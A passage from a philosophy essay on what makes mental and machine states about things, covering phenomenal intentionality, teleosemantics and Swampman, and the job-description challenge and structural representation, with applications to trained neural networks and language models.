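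The claim about behaviour and neurons is the weak step. Someone who wants water but knows no chemistry will ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O", while someone who wants H₂O will reach for it. The two would also tend to draw different conclusions from what they read. Searle can answer that any finite set of such facts is compatible with more than one way of thinking, and this has become a central argument for a more general theory.

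### Phenomenal intentionality

According to *Consciousness and Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget 2022), philosophers in recent decades widely assumed that consciousness and intentionality were independent. Terence Horgan and John Tienson challenged this in a 2002 paper that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* calls seminal. They argued that some states are about things purely because of what it is like to be in them. They and others, including Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici, developed this idea into *phenomenal intentionality theory*. On this theory, experience is the source of all original content, and it needs no interpreter because having an experience already amounts to having something appear a certain way.

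One argument starts from a brain that scientists have kept in a vat since it formed, feeding it signals that give it exactly the experiences of an ordinary person. Suppose both seem to see a red cup on a table. The ordinary person is right, but the brain is wrong because there is no cup in front of it. The brain can be wrong only if its experience is about something. Since it has never had any contact with cups or tables, its experience must get its content from what the experience is like, not from such contact.

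Opponents can deny that the isolated brain would have these experiences, but this is hard to do without giving up the common assumption that experience depends on what happens in the brain. They can also accept the experiences but deny that they are about cups. *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (Mendelovici 2023) discusses David Papineau, who takes this second view. Papineau holds that sensory experiences are intrinsic states of a person that happen to correlate with things in the world, and that their conscious features alone do not make them true or false. On his view, the isolated brain would have a vivid experience that was not about anything. Most people find it natural to say that the brain is mistaken, perhaps because they imagine themselves in its place, with their own history of seeing and using cups.

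Another argument is that a state's causes and uses leave its content too vague. A state that arises whenever a rabbit is near also arises whenever a collection of joined rabbit parts is near, and an animal that uses the state to catch rabbits also catches the parts. But people who think about rabbits seem to know that they aren't thinking about collections of parts. The philosopher P. Woodward argues that theories based only on how states function inside a system cannot explain why our thoughts have such definite contents. He says that adding relations to outside objects creates a *mismatch* instead. Colours are the usual example. A visual state may track how a surface reflects different wavelengths, but to the person looking, a tomato seems to be a simple, uniform red, not to have a complicated pattern of reflection. A theory that says a state represents whatever it tracks would therefore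 give the state the wrong content.

Woodward thinks these problems have a deeper source, which is that causal relations alone cannot make anything be about anything. His opponents deny this, so it cannot count as evidence against them. The argument from definite content is stronger, but it depends on thinking of rabbits feeling different from thinking of rabbit parts. Supporters point out that "flying planes can be dangerous" feels different when taken to be about pilots than when taken to be about aircraft. Husserl similarly compared hearing an unknown word as mere sound with hearing it again after learning its meaning. These examples show that understanding changes experience, but not that the change is fine enough to distinguish rabbits from their parts, or that it fixes the meaning rather than resulting from it.

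Most defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that some states derive their content from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* reports that only a few, including David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Mendelovici, accept the strong version, on which only experiences have intentionality.

### Unconscious perception and standing beliefs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the obvious difficulty for the strong version is that there may not be enough conscious states to account for everything people believe and perceive. Some people with damage to the visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when experimenters press them to guess where a light is in that region, they point to it much more often than chance would predict. Psychologists explain this condition, called *blindsight*, by saying that the brain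 has registered where the light is. If a patient points left when the light is on the right, it is natural to suppose that an unconscious state has misrepresented the light's position.

Searle can say that the patient's state is of a kind that could be conscious and that the injury prevents it. This reply does not cover the early stages of ordinary vision, in which the brain compares the images from the two eyes to work out distances. Nobody is ever conscious of those comparisons, and Searle accepts that they are mere physical processes without content. Strong defenders of phenomenal intentionality say much the same about all unconscious perception, which they describe as tracking things without being about them. They can keep every prediction a psychologist makes, but they have to explain away the distinction between correct and mistaken processing, which the psychologist's explanation depends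 on.

Kriegel's answer requires giving up less. He holds that an unconscious state has content if an ideal interpreter would assign that content to it in making sense of the person's behaviour. The interpreter's own conscious thoughts have original content, and the unconscious state's content derives from them. This lets psychologists keep attributing content to unconscious states, but it also makes derived content legitimate. If a state in a person's visual system can be wrong in this derived sense, so can a state in a machine, provided an ideal interpreter would have equally good reasons to assign it content.

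Standing beliefs cause a different problem. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, although they aren't consciously thinking about Paris. The usual reply, which resembles Searle's, is that the sleeper is disposed to think consciously that Paris is in France when the question comes up. A strong defender can add that the sleeper strictly has no belief, only this disposition.

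The reply works for simple cases, but it needs a restriction. A steady supply of blood to the brain also helps to produce the conscious thought, yet the blood supply is not about Paris. To pick out the right brain state, a defender has to describe its role in storing and retrieving the fact. The defender can accept this and still insist that the content comes from the conscious thought, but the explanation then has to include how the state is used.

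### The regress and the mystery

Saying that a representation needs an interpreter may lead to an infinite regress. Robins and De Brigard point out that derived intentionality cannot explain how brains come to have content, because it depends on what people already think. If a thought also needed an interpreter, the interpretation would be another thought that needed interpreting, and no thought would ever get a meaning.

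Husserl himself used this argument against mental images. To take something as a picture, a person must first perceive it. If perceiving it required another picture in the mind, the person would have to perceive that one too, and so on. His own account avoids the regress because, in apprehension, someone looking at a box has sensations and sees the box, without looking at the sensations and reading them. "I do not see my sensations", he writes. Phenomenal intentionality theorists stop the regress in the same way, since they think an experience is about something without anyone having to interpret it.

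Conscious experience is a legitimate place to stop the regress of interpreters, but the regress does not show that it is the only one. It shows that if anything has content, some states must have it without an interpreter who already understands them. These could be conscious experiences or states that simpler mechanisms use without understanding them, as brakes respond to a signal without reading it. Dennett would drop the demand for original intentionality.

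Bergson would object that consciousness is exactly the kind of ingredient his dilemma was meant to exclude, and that saying experience makes a state be about something does not explain how it does so.

Searle denies that consciousness is foreign to matter. He considers intentionality a biological phenomenon that brains produce, no more mysterious than digestion or the production of milk. But biologists can explain step by step how a gland makes milk, and nobody can yet do that for a conscious thought. Phenomenal intentionality theorists reply more modestly that everyone who believes in consciousness already has to explain it, so explaining aboutness through consciousness reduces two apparent mysteries to one.

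This view leaves less to explain only if an explanation of experience would also explain aboutness. Husserl's own account gives a reason to doubt that it would. He thought that the pain of a burn, like a sensation of roughness, is conscious but not in itself about anything. It becomes part of a perception of the burned hand only through apprehension. If he was right, some experiences are about something and others are not, so someone who had explained why a burn hurts would still have to explain why a thought is about Paris. Horgan and Tienson avoid this problem by holding that all mental states, including pains, are about something. Their version leaves less to explain than Husserl's, but it commits them to a disputed claim about pain.

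### What follows for machines

If phenomenal intentionality theory is true and the driving network has no experiences, then the camera image, the idle unit, the working unit and the accidental copy have no original content. They have at most the content that people give them. An engineer could connect a dial to the idle unit and use it as a wetness meter, and it would then indicate wet roads to the engineer just as well as the working unit does. On Kriegel's test, however, an ideal interpreter would have a reason to treat the two units differently, because only the working unit helps to explain why the car brakes.

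The accidental copy should get the same verdict as the working unit. Most of these theorists think experience depends on a system's present physical state, and the two networks could run on identical hardware. Their different histories would then not affect whether either network has experiences or what original content, if any, it has.

On this theory, a chatbot's words get derived content from the shared practice of English speakers. They have no such practice for the activations that produce the words, so the activations have derived content only if someone interprets them, as researchers do when they train a probe on them, or if it is enough that an ideal interpreter would interpret them.

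So on this theory, nobody can settle whether a language model has original content without first settling whether it is conscious. Showing that it is conscious would not be enough, because its experiences might be unrelated to the cities and people in its text, and a particular activation might contribute nothing to those experiences.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive and that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current course. His argument is about experience, not content, but anyone who combines it with phenomenal intentionality theory should conclude that today's models have no original content. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject that conclusion. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they set consciousness aside and argue that language models have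 beliefs, knowledge and intentions, based on what the models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They answer the objection that the models lack intrinsic intentionality by arguing that the supposed requirements for cognition are either met or unnecessary. A phenomenal intentionality theorist will not accept behaviour as sufficient evidence, since Searle designed the Chinese room to produce the right answers without understanding.

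## The view that a history of selection must be added

Philosophers who want to explain aboutness without starting from experience have usually started from causes. The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Jerry Fodor, who wanted to improve on this proposal, called it the *crude causal theory*. Philosophers write the names of mental states in capitals, so HORSE is whatever state occurs in people's brains when they think of horses. On the crude theory, HORSE is about horses because horses reliably cause it.

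### The disjunction problem

The crude theory makes error impossible, as with the frog that snaps at a bee. If dark cows at dusk also produce HORSE quite reliably, then on this theory HORSE is about anything that is a horse or a dark cow, and someone who takes a dark cow for a horse has made no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a 1984 article by Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known name, the *disjunction problem*. A disjunction is an "or" statement, such as "a horse or a dark cow."

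Looking for the strongest correlation doesn't help. If horses account for 90 per cent of the occurrences of HORSE and dark cows for the rest, the state correlates more strongly with "horse or dark cow" than with "horse". Robins and De Brigard make a similar point about a frog, for which it is always more probable that a fly or an eagle is nearby than that a fly is.

Thoughts about absent things are a problem for the view that a representation is about whatever causes it, even when nobody is mistaken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his childhood cat. Talk about a dog has caused Scott's mental representation CAT, but he isn't thinking about talk of dogs.

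One remedy is to count only what causes the state in good conditions, such as daylight and close range. But we cannot say which conditions are good until we know what the state is about, since daylight is good for seeing horses and bad for seeing stars.

Fodor's own remedy was *asymmetric dependence*. Cows produce HORSE only because horses do. If horses stopped producing it, cows would too, but if cows stopped, horses would still produce it. This gives the right answer about the cow without appealing to the past. However, Robins and De Brigard report the complaint that Fodor has no principled way to say which link is basic. The cow link may depend on the horse link only because HORSE already means "horse", which is what the theory had to explain.

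### What function adds

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts today. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function, which is why doctors say it is failing. A function is therefore a standard that a thing can fail to meet, even though nobody set it.

*Teleosemantics* applies this idea to content. If selection kept a state because it responded to horses, then its response to a cow is a failure, however often it happens.

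Most definitions of function since the philosopher Larry Wright's require selection, in which some variants survive and others disappear because of their effects. Wright proposed that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z. Later definitions add selection because Wright's counts some effects that aren't functions. For example, if a man grips a live electric pole, the current may clench his muscles so that he can't let go. His grip is then there because it lets the current through him, but conducting electricity is not its function.

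Fred Dretske combined function with *indication*. He defined a state as indicating a condition if, given certain background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring doorbells, but not once squirrels start ringing them too. A state cannot indicate a condition that does not hold, but it can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

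In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske described how learning can give a state such a function. Suppose a state in an animal's brain indicates food, and the animal gets a reward when it makes a certain movement while in that state. Learning then connects the state to the movement. The state now causes the movement because it indicated food, and indicating food has become its function.

Dretske's strict definition requires the state to indicate food with certainty while learning recruits it, so the animal cannot make a single mistake during that period. Fodor doubted that real learning often meets this condition.

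Ruth Millikan instead looks to the mechanism that uses the state, which she calls its *consumer*. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. On her view, a state's content is the condition that had to hold on the past occasions when the state helped its consumer do what it was selected to do. The condition only had to hold often enough for the consumer to benefit, so a beaver's alarm can be about danger even if many alarms are false.

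Karen Neander explains what a state represents by looking to the mechanism that produces it. On her view, a sensory system has the function of going into a certain state in response to a certain thing, and the state represents that thing. In a review of the same title, Martinez calls Neander's 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental* the first full-length defence of this approach.

Neander also has to explain why a frog's visual state is about something in front of the frog rather than the reflected light or the image on its retina, which also cause the state. Her rule is that a state represents the distant cause if selection favoured responding to the nearer causes only as a means of responding to the distant one. A frog responds to light as a means of responding to the object that reflected it, not the reverse.

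### The toad and the stripe

Toads and frogs turn toward small moving things and snap at them. From the 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert studied which features of a moving object trigger this behaviour. doc.surf's *Vision in toads* describes how he placed a toad in a small glass cylinder, moved a cardboard stripe around the outside and recorded how fast the toad turned. Toads preferred a stripe moving lengthwise, as a crawling worm does, to the same stripe moving broadside on.

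In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan summarizes the findings about the toad's brain that Neander relies on. Three kinds of cell carry signals from the retina to the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain. They respond differently to moving things, but their responses do not match what the toad does. Neighbouring cells in the tectum receive signals from neighbouring parts of the visual field, so the tectum contains maps of the scene. One class of tectal cell, T5-2, responds selectively to worm-like movement in its own part of the field, and its activity directly makes the toad turn toward that place. If anything in the toad's brain represents its prey, activity in these cells is the best candidate.

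The experiments do not by themselves show what a T5-2 cell's activity means. A toad that snaps at cardboard has made a mistake if the activity means "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

Fodor argued that selection cannot decide whether a frog's state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping also go together, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This reply works for hearts but doesn't settle the frog's case, because the fly's appearance and its nutrients both made a difference, the first by setting off the snap and the second by feeding the frog.

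Millikan answers that the frog's state means "frog food", since snapping helped frogs survive only when there was food to catch. Critics object that snapping also helped only when the fly carried no fatal infection and no crow was nearby to eat the frog, so by her reasoning the content should include these conditions too. Millikan can exclude gravity and oxygen, because they were always present, whatever the frog's state. It is less clear that she can exclude crows and infections, which are present only some of the time.

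Neander's answer is "small, dark, moving thing", or, for the toad, something worm-like and moving. The frog's visual system has no sensitivity to nutrition as such, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, another review of her book, reports that she also uses a second principle, that the brain has to extract visual content from what reaches the retinas. Her account still allows for mistakes, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own legs. But when a healthy toad snaps at cardboard, its visual state is accurate, and the toad is just unlucky that the cardboard isn't food.

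Other philosophers think there may be no fact about exactly what the frog's state represents. Daniel Dennett sees nothing wrong with leaving its content indeterminate, and David Papineau thinks content is indeterminate in any creature that lacks separate beliefs and desires. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner sees a persistent tension between giving states definite contents and leaving room for error in theories that look to the past. Neander, for example, makes the content definite by counting fewer of the frog's snaps as mistakes.

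Neander has the better case about T5-2 cells, since her answer matches what the cells respond to. Egan agrees, but argues that the history of selection played no part in supporting that answer. Researchers found out what the cells respond to by experimenting on living toads, and only then could anyone say what selection had favoured the cells for. A teleosemanticist can reply that how we discover a function is a separate question from what makes it a function.

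Egan then needs another standard of error, which she takes from mathematics. If a system that adds gives 99 for 57 + 43, it has made a mistake, whatever its origins. But the same system could be correctly following a different rule that gives 99 for those numbers. Something has to make addition the right description of what the system does, and a history of selection could do that.

### Swampman

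A theory that bases content on the past can imply that only one of two physically identical systems represents anything, as with the replica of an organism mentioned earlier. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says these theories are controversial because they make present thoughts depend on history.

*On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) quotes the best-known illustration, a 1987 story by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, reduces Davidson to his elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This *Swampman* moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson denied that the replica could recognize his friends, since it had never met them, or mean anything by the sounds it made. Millikan had published a similar case in 1984. Davidson was more concerned with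 the replica's lack of a personal past, while Millikan was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary history.

Many people find this verdict unbelievable. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which it was the main reason philosophers sympathetic to naturalistic theories did not accept teleosemantics. Conscious experience makes the verdict even harder to accept. If experience depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato. It then presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that impression appears to be about something. Dretske avoided this conclusion by holding that Swampman is not conscious at all, but many people will find that no easier to believe.

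Dretske also used the example of a car to try to weaken the intuition about Swampman. A freak storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" does not move with the fuel. People are tempted to call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to do anything, so it is not failing to do anything it was meant to do. The example is persuasive about gauges, but it does less to explain away the intuition about Swampman, because nobody supposes that anything seems a certain way to a car.

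Millikan grants that the dispute might be merely verbal, since a human past and a human brain normally occur together and the word "thought" may not settle what to say about a being that has only the brain. She then argues that human psychology is a science of a historical group. We can learn about people in general by studying a few of them because they all descend from common ancestors by copying. Swampman is exactly like Davidson but belongs to no such group, so nothing in him works properly or improperly. She says that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. This argument shows that Swampman would be an odd subject for human psychology, but it shows that he has no thoughts only if thinking requires a function, which is the point in dispute.

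Millikan's second argument, that Swampman's present dispositions can't settle what his thoughts are about, is stronger. Suppose he mistakes his "wife's" sister for his "wife" in the garden. To call this an error, we have to set aside what he actually responded to and ask how he would respond in other circumstances. We then have to decide which circumstances count. They might include his wife in a clever disguise, a lookalike who lives in Australia, or a field of mechanical rabbits at Disneyland. Counting only normal conditions doesn't settle this, because what is normal differs between people and deep-sea fish, and between someone who has learned to read a thermometer and someone who hasn't. Millikan concludes that only history can fix what is normal for a given thinker. She is right that present dispositions alone leave the matter open. But the dispute about the frog shows that history can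 leave it open too, so her argument shows at most that history is necessary.

Papineau gives a different reply in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. He used to say that a good scientific theory can overrule intuitions. He changed his reply after a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat, given that they had no beliefs or plans, and he agreed that it would be wrong. He now compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. Chemists found out what the clear, drinkable liquid around us consists of, and an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes the same but has a different composition is no evidence against them. Similarly, he says, teleosemantics is about which states actually play the role of beliefs and desires, and these turn out to be states with a history of selection. A merely possible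 Swampman does not count against this claim, although plenty of actual ones would refute it.

Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that dismissing Swampman as fictional does not answer the objection, and restates it using only real organisms. Papineau's reply also has a drawback. If states without a history could do everything we care about in beliefs, then history explains how representations arose on Earth but may not be necessary for a state to be a representation. The difference could matter in practice because engineers can build systems that never evolved.

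### What would count as selection in a network

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most serious objection to teleosemantics is that nobody has shown how it could account for sophisticated concepts. Evolution could not have favoured responding to tomorrow, which has never affected anyone's survival, or to quarks in particular, since they are everywhere. Part of the usual answer is that evolution is not the only kind of selection. Dretske and Papineau appeal to learning, and Millikan argues that evolution can produce a general mechanism for learning faces, which then acquires the function of recognizing one particular face. If learning can provide functions within a lifetime, training might also provide them in a neural network.

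In the simplest method of training, the program replaces each weight *w* with

*w* − *η* ∂*E*/∂*w*,

where *E* is the error, *η* is a small positive number and ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as the weight increases. If increasing a weight would raise the error, the program lowers the weight, and if increasing it would reduce the error, the program raises it.

Training differs from natural selection in that it involves no population of competing networks that reproduce, and the program calculates what a small change would do instead of testing which variants succeed. Justin Garson has argued that selection requires only that some things persist because of their effects while others don't, even if nothing reproduces. Philosophers disagree about how broadly to apply the term, but anyone who counts animal learning as selection has little reason to exclude training.

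In the driving example, the people who ran the training chose the recordings and the measure of error, but nobody decided that a particular unit should respond to wet roads. This is a reason to doubt that the unit's content is derived from their intentions. Similarly, a breeder who keeps the fastest dogs may know nothing about their hearts, even though the hearts change because of what they contribute to speed.

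On all three accounts, the idle unit represents nothing. A unit's activation *a* affects the error only through its outgoing weights. If these are *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, and *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the sums computed by the units that they lead to, then

∂*E*/∂*a* = *v*₁ ∂*E*/∂*z*₁ + … + *v*ₘ ∂*E*/∂*z*ₘ.

For the idle unit, every term is zero, so training did not change its incoming weights. Its correlation with wet roads is a side effect, like the heart's thump, so its high activation for dark asphalt is not a mistake.

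The working unit does have a function, but this is hard to square with Dretske's strict definition of indication. If half the pictures show wet roads and half show dry ones, the road is wet in 95 of every 100 cases of high activation. Because the match is imperfect, the unit never strictly indicated a wet road, and training could not have recruited it for doing so. Dretske's account fits networks only if the definition allows some unreliability. Millikan's and Neander's accounts do not have this problem.

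Their accounts may differ, however, on what the unit is about. The wetness of the road causes the streaks of reflected light, so it can cause the unit to activate, whereas a fly's nutritional value does not cause the frog's cells to respond. By Neander's rule, the unit represents a wet road because it responds to streaks as a means of responding to wetness. Millikan would ask what had to be true for earlier braking to reduce the error. The immediate answer is that the recorded driver had braked early, and the wet road matters because it explains why. Anyone applying her theory therefore has to choose between "wet road" and "a careful driver would brake here". This choice becomes more pressing for language models, because their initial training compares their predictions only with text.

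The accidental copy has no history of training, so on these theories it represents nothing, and when it slows the car for dark asphalt, it has not mistaken the asphalt for a wet road. Papineau can treat this case as he treats Swampman, since it will never occur. An ordinary copy of a trained network is different. Its weights have their values because the original was trained, much as an animal has its genes because its ancestors survived.

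Further training might not give the accidental copy a function. If no small change to its weights would reduce the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is zero for every weight and the program doesn't change them. Biologists have a similar problem with traits that no longer vary, and one proposal is that a trait keeps its function through such a period if it is still useful. But the copy has no earlier function to keep. On a strict reading, it could drive safely for years without representing anything. A looser reading would give it a function once its owners kept it over other networks because it braked well on wet roads.

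## The view that the state must be used as a stand-in

Danger reliably triggers a rush of adrenalin, and the rush has an evolved function. Millikan has allowed that it comes close to being a representation. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) takes her concession as a sign that theories based on selection leave something out. He says they explain how a state could misrepresent but don't explain in enough detail what a state does when it represents.

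### The job description challenge

Ramsey starts from the representations people use every day. Driftwood on an uninhabited beach might happen to lie in the shape of the route to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it to find the lake. Ramsey concludes that being a representation, like being a hammer or a door stop, is a matter of doing a certain job. So anyone who says that a brain or a machine contains representations has to explain, in physical or computational terms, what that job is and how some state does it. He calls this the *job description challenge*.

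He compares it with a claim about a pump. Suppose a biologist says that an organ contains a pump and, when asked how the pump works, says that it absorbs a certain chemical and does nothing else. The biologist has described a sponge. Likewise, a theory is not about representations just because its author uses the word.

The challenge differs from the question of what gives a state its content. A walker can use a compass needle to find north because the needle's position depends on the earth's magnetic field. That dependence explains the needle's content, but someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. Ramsey thinks philosophers have worked mostly on content and neglected use.

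An answer can be too loose. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey points out that his digestion sometimes takes in a cold beer, and what it does next depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer would designate his lunch. An answer can also be too strict if it requires a reader inside the brain, which starts the regress of interpreters again. Ramsey wants a job that a mechanism could do without understanding anything, but that people would still recognize as representing.

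According to Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the philosopher Rupert (2018) rejects that last condition, arguing that a scientific concept of representation need not answer to the ordinary one. Ramsey had already argued against this view in his book. He imagines a "representational theory of diseases" that uses "representation" as a name for viruses and bacteria. The viruses and bacteria would explain the illnesses, but calling them representations would explain nothing. This shows that some link with the ordinary concept is necessary, though not how close it has to be. The most important part of the ordinary concept is probably error, since scientists who posit representations expect to explain some failures of behaviour by saying that the system got the world wrong. If a state supports that kind of explanation, it matters less whether people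 would naturally call it a representation.

### Detectors and the firing pin

Neuroscientists often say that a cell represents whatever reliably activates it. Ramsey calls this the *receptor notion* of representation. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, lists things researchers apply it to, including edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. Ramsey objects that the same reasoning applies to a gun. Pulling the trigger reliably moves the firing pin, so the pin would represent the state of the trigger. Smoke would likewise represent fire, and rusting iron would represent water and oxygen. Ward cites another of Ramsey's examples, the immune system, which responds consistently to infections but does not have the job of representing them.

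The firing pin is a better example than the smoke because it is more than a by-product. Gunsmiths put it there so that it would move when someone pulled the trigger, and its movement fires the cartridge. It therefore has a reliable cause, a purpose and an effect that depends on both. Akagi takes Ramsey's objection to apply even to Dretske's theory, on which a state must have the function of indicating something. A follower of Dretske can answer that the pin's function is to strike the cartridge, not to indicate anything. But they would then need to explain how having the function of indicating a condition differs from having the function of doing something when that condition occurs, which is what Ramsey asked for.

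Ramsey thinks maps and models meet the challenge. He borrows a distinction from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who divided signs into *icons*, which resemble their objects; *indices*, such as tree rings, which have a causal or lawlike connection with their objects; and *symbols*, such as words, which depend on convention. Ramsey argues that only icons could function as signs inside a mechanism that has no mind to interpret them.

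A toy car like one the philosopher Robert Cummins described shows how this could work. The car has no sensors. As it rolls forward, a pin attached to the steering follows a slot cut in a card. The slot bends the same way as the track, so the car gets round every corner. Another car could get round the same track with a feeler on each side that turns the wheels away whenever it touches a wall. Like the firing pin, the feelers pass on a push. The slot instead guides the car by matching the shape of the track, so a slot of the wrong shape would make the car crash. It is natural to say that such a card is wrong about the track, even though nothing in the car reads it.

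### What a structural match is

The match between the slot and the track is a *structural correspondence*, meaning that relations among the parts of one thing mirror relations among the parts of another. Facchin (2023), in *Neural representations unobserved*, uses a deliberately undemanding definition. Let *V* be a set of parts of the vehicle and *T* a set of parts of the target, which is the thing it represents. There must be a mapping *f* that pairs each member of *V* with a different member of *T*. There must also be a relation *R* among the members of *V* and a relation *Q* among the members of *T* such that, for any *a* and *b* in *V*,

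if *a* *R* *b*, then *f*(*a*) *Q* *f*(*b*).

Take a map with three dots, *a*, *b* and *c*, for the towns A, B and C. On paper, *a* is 1 centimetre from *b*, *b* is 2 centimetres from *c*, and *a* is 2.5 centimetres from *c*. The towns are 10, 20 and 25 kilometres apart. Whenever two dots are *k* centimetres apart, their towns are 10*k* kilometres apart, so

distance between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) = 10 km/cm × distance between *x* and *y*.

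Someone at home can therefore use a ruler to work out that going from A to C through B adds 5 kilometres to the journey. A map can fail in two ways, which Facchin illustrates with Paris and Rome. If one dot stood for both cities, the dots and cities would not be paired one to one. If the map put Rome north of Paris, the dots would be paired with the right cities, but the relation between them would be wrong.

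Facchin says that structural representations never have the ambiguity that troubled causal theories. The pairing is one-to-one, so if *a* is 1 centimetre from *b*, this can mean only that A is 10 kilometres from B, never that A or some other town is. This is true once we know which pairing to use, but we cannot learn that from a structural correspondence.

### Why a match is not enough

Resemblance, like correlation, is symmetric. If a map matches the towns it shows, the towns match the map equally well, but they do not represent it.

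A match is also far too easy to find. Three coins can be paired with the three towns in any way you like. Suppose we call two coins "*k*-linked" if their towns are 10*k* kilometres apart. The relation of being *k*-linked then mirrors the distances between the towns, so the coins correspond structurally to the towns. The same method works for any two collections with the same number of members. The mathematician Max Newman used it in 1928 against Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He argued that, on that view, we would know little more than how many things there are.

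Even if we rule out invented relations and accept only natural ones, such as distance, the three dots still match any three places whose distances are in the same proportions, whether towns in another country or stars. So a structural match can settle how a map shows its target, but not which target it has. Facchin accepts this, and says that a road map is about a particular region because of how people make and use it, and that a state in a brain might get its target from a causal link or from its function.

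Requiring that the state be used as a stand-in narrows the choice. Facchin works with four conditions that the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski proposed. The vehicle must match its target structurally, and the match must guide what the system does about the target. The match must be able to guide the system even when the system has no contact with the target, as when a traveller plans tomorrow's route. The system must also be able to detect the errors that result. When someone follows a map, they are more likely to arrive if it matches the terrain more closely, which we can test by altering the map. The coins don't work this way, because nobody could find a route from the *k*-links without already knowing the distances between the towns.

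The third condition, decoupling from the target, excludes a key, which arguably meets the first two. The key's shape matches the inside of its lock, and it opens the lock because of that match. But it does nothing until it is in the lock, and few people would say that it represents the lock. The toy car's card is harder to classify. It is in use only while the car is on the track, but it guides the car round a corner without any signal from that corner.

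These conditions also make the line between maps and detectors less sharp than Ramsey needs. The possible heights of a column of mercury have the same order as the temperatures that produce them. Sprevak and Fallon report an argument by Corey Maley that this is the same kind of representation as a map or photograph, but with one dimension instead of several. Even the firing pin has two positions that match the two positions of the trigger. If every detector with more than one state has a structural correspondence with what it detects, that correspondence can't distinguish maps from detectors. The difference has to be in how the system uses the relations among its states. In the example of the three towns, the ruler is used to compare distances, but nothing in the gun compares the positions of the pin.

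If Ramsey were right that only map-like states qualify, representation might be rare. He thinks that older theories of the mind as a computer that manipulates symbols do posit real representations, but that most theories based on neural networks do not. He compares the newer theorists with Copernicus, who kept the solid spheres thought to carry the stars although his own astronomy no longer needed them. Facchin goes further and argues that neuroscientists have not observed structural representations in the brain, whether in single cells, in maps across the cortex or in the activity patterns of groups of neurons. Others defend the structural account, including Lee and Calder (2023) in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*.

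### Shea's theory

Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives the most developed account of how use could give a state content. Shea counts both detectors and maps as representations if a system uses them in the right way. His theory starts by describing what the system achieves, without mentioning representation.

A system has a *task function* if it produces some outcome robustly and there is a suitable reason why it does so. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A rat does this when it reaches its food from many starting points and finds a way round when someone blocks its usual path. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim also produces its outcome robustly, but the rat differs because something has stabilized its success. Shea says that evolution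 can do this, as can learning from feedback, as when reaching food makes the rat more likely to repeat what it did. An outcome can also be stabilized because it helps the individual persist, since an animal that keeps finding food stays alive to look for more. He counts deliberate design as another source of task functions.

The system must then contain states with an *exploitable relation* to the world. The relation may be a correlation, meaning that some condition is more or less likely to hold when a state occurs, and not by coincidence. Or it may be a structural correspondence, provided that the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among its own states and that the matching relation in the world matters to the task. The first requirement excludes the *k*-links.

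Most states correlate with many things, so Shea adds a rule for choosing among them. A state represents the condition whose relation to it directly explains how the system achieves its task. The frog's visual state correlates with small, dark, moving things, but this helps the frog feed only because such things are usually food. The state's correlation with food explains the frog's success directly. By this rule the state seems to be about food, which puts Shea nearer to Millikan than to Neander. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet, its state wrongly represents the pellet as food, and this error helps explain why the frog stays hungry.

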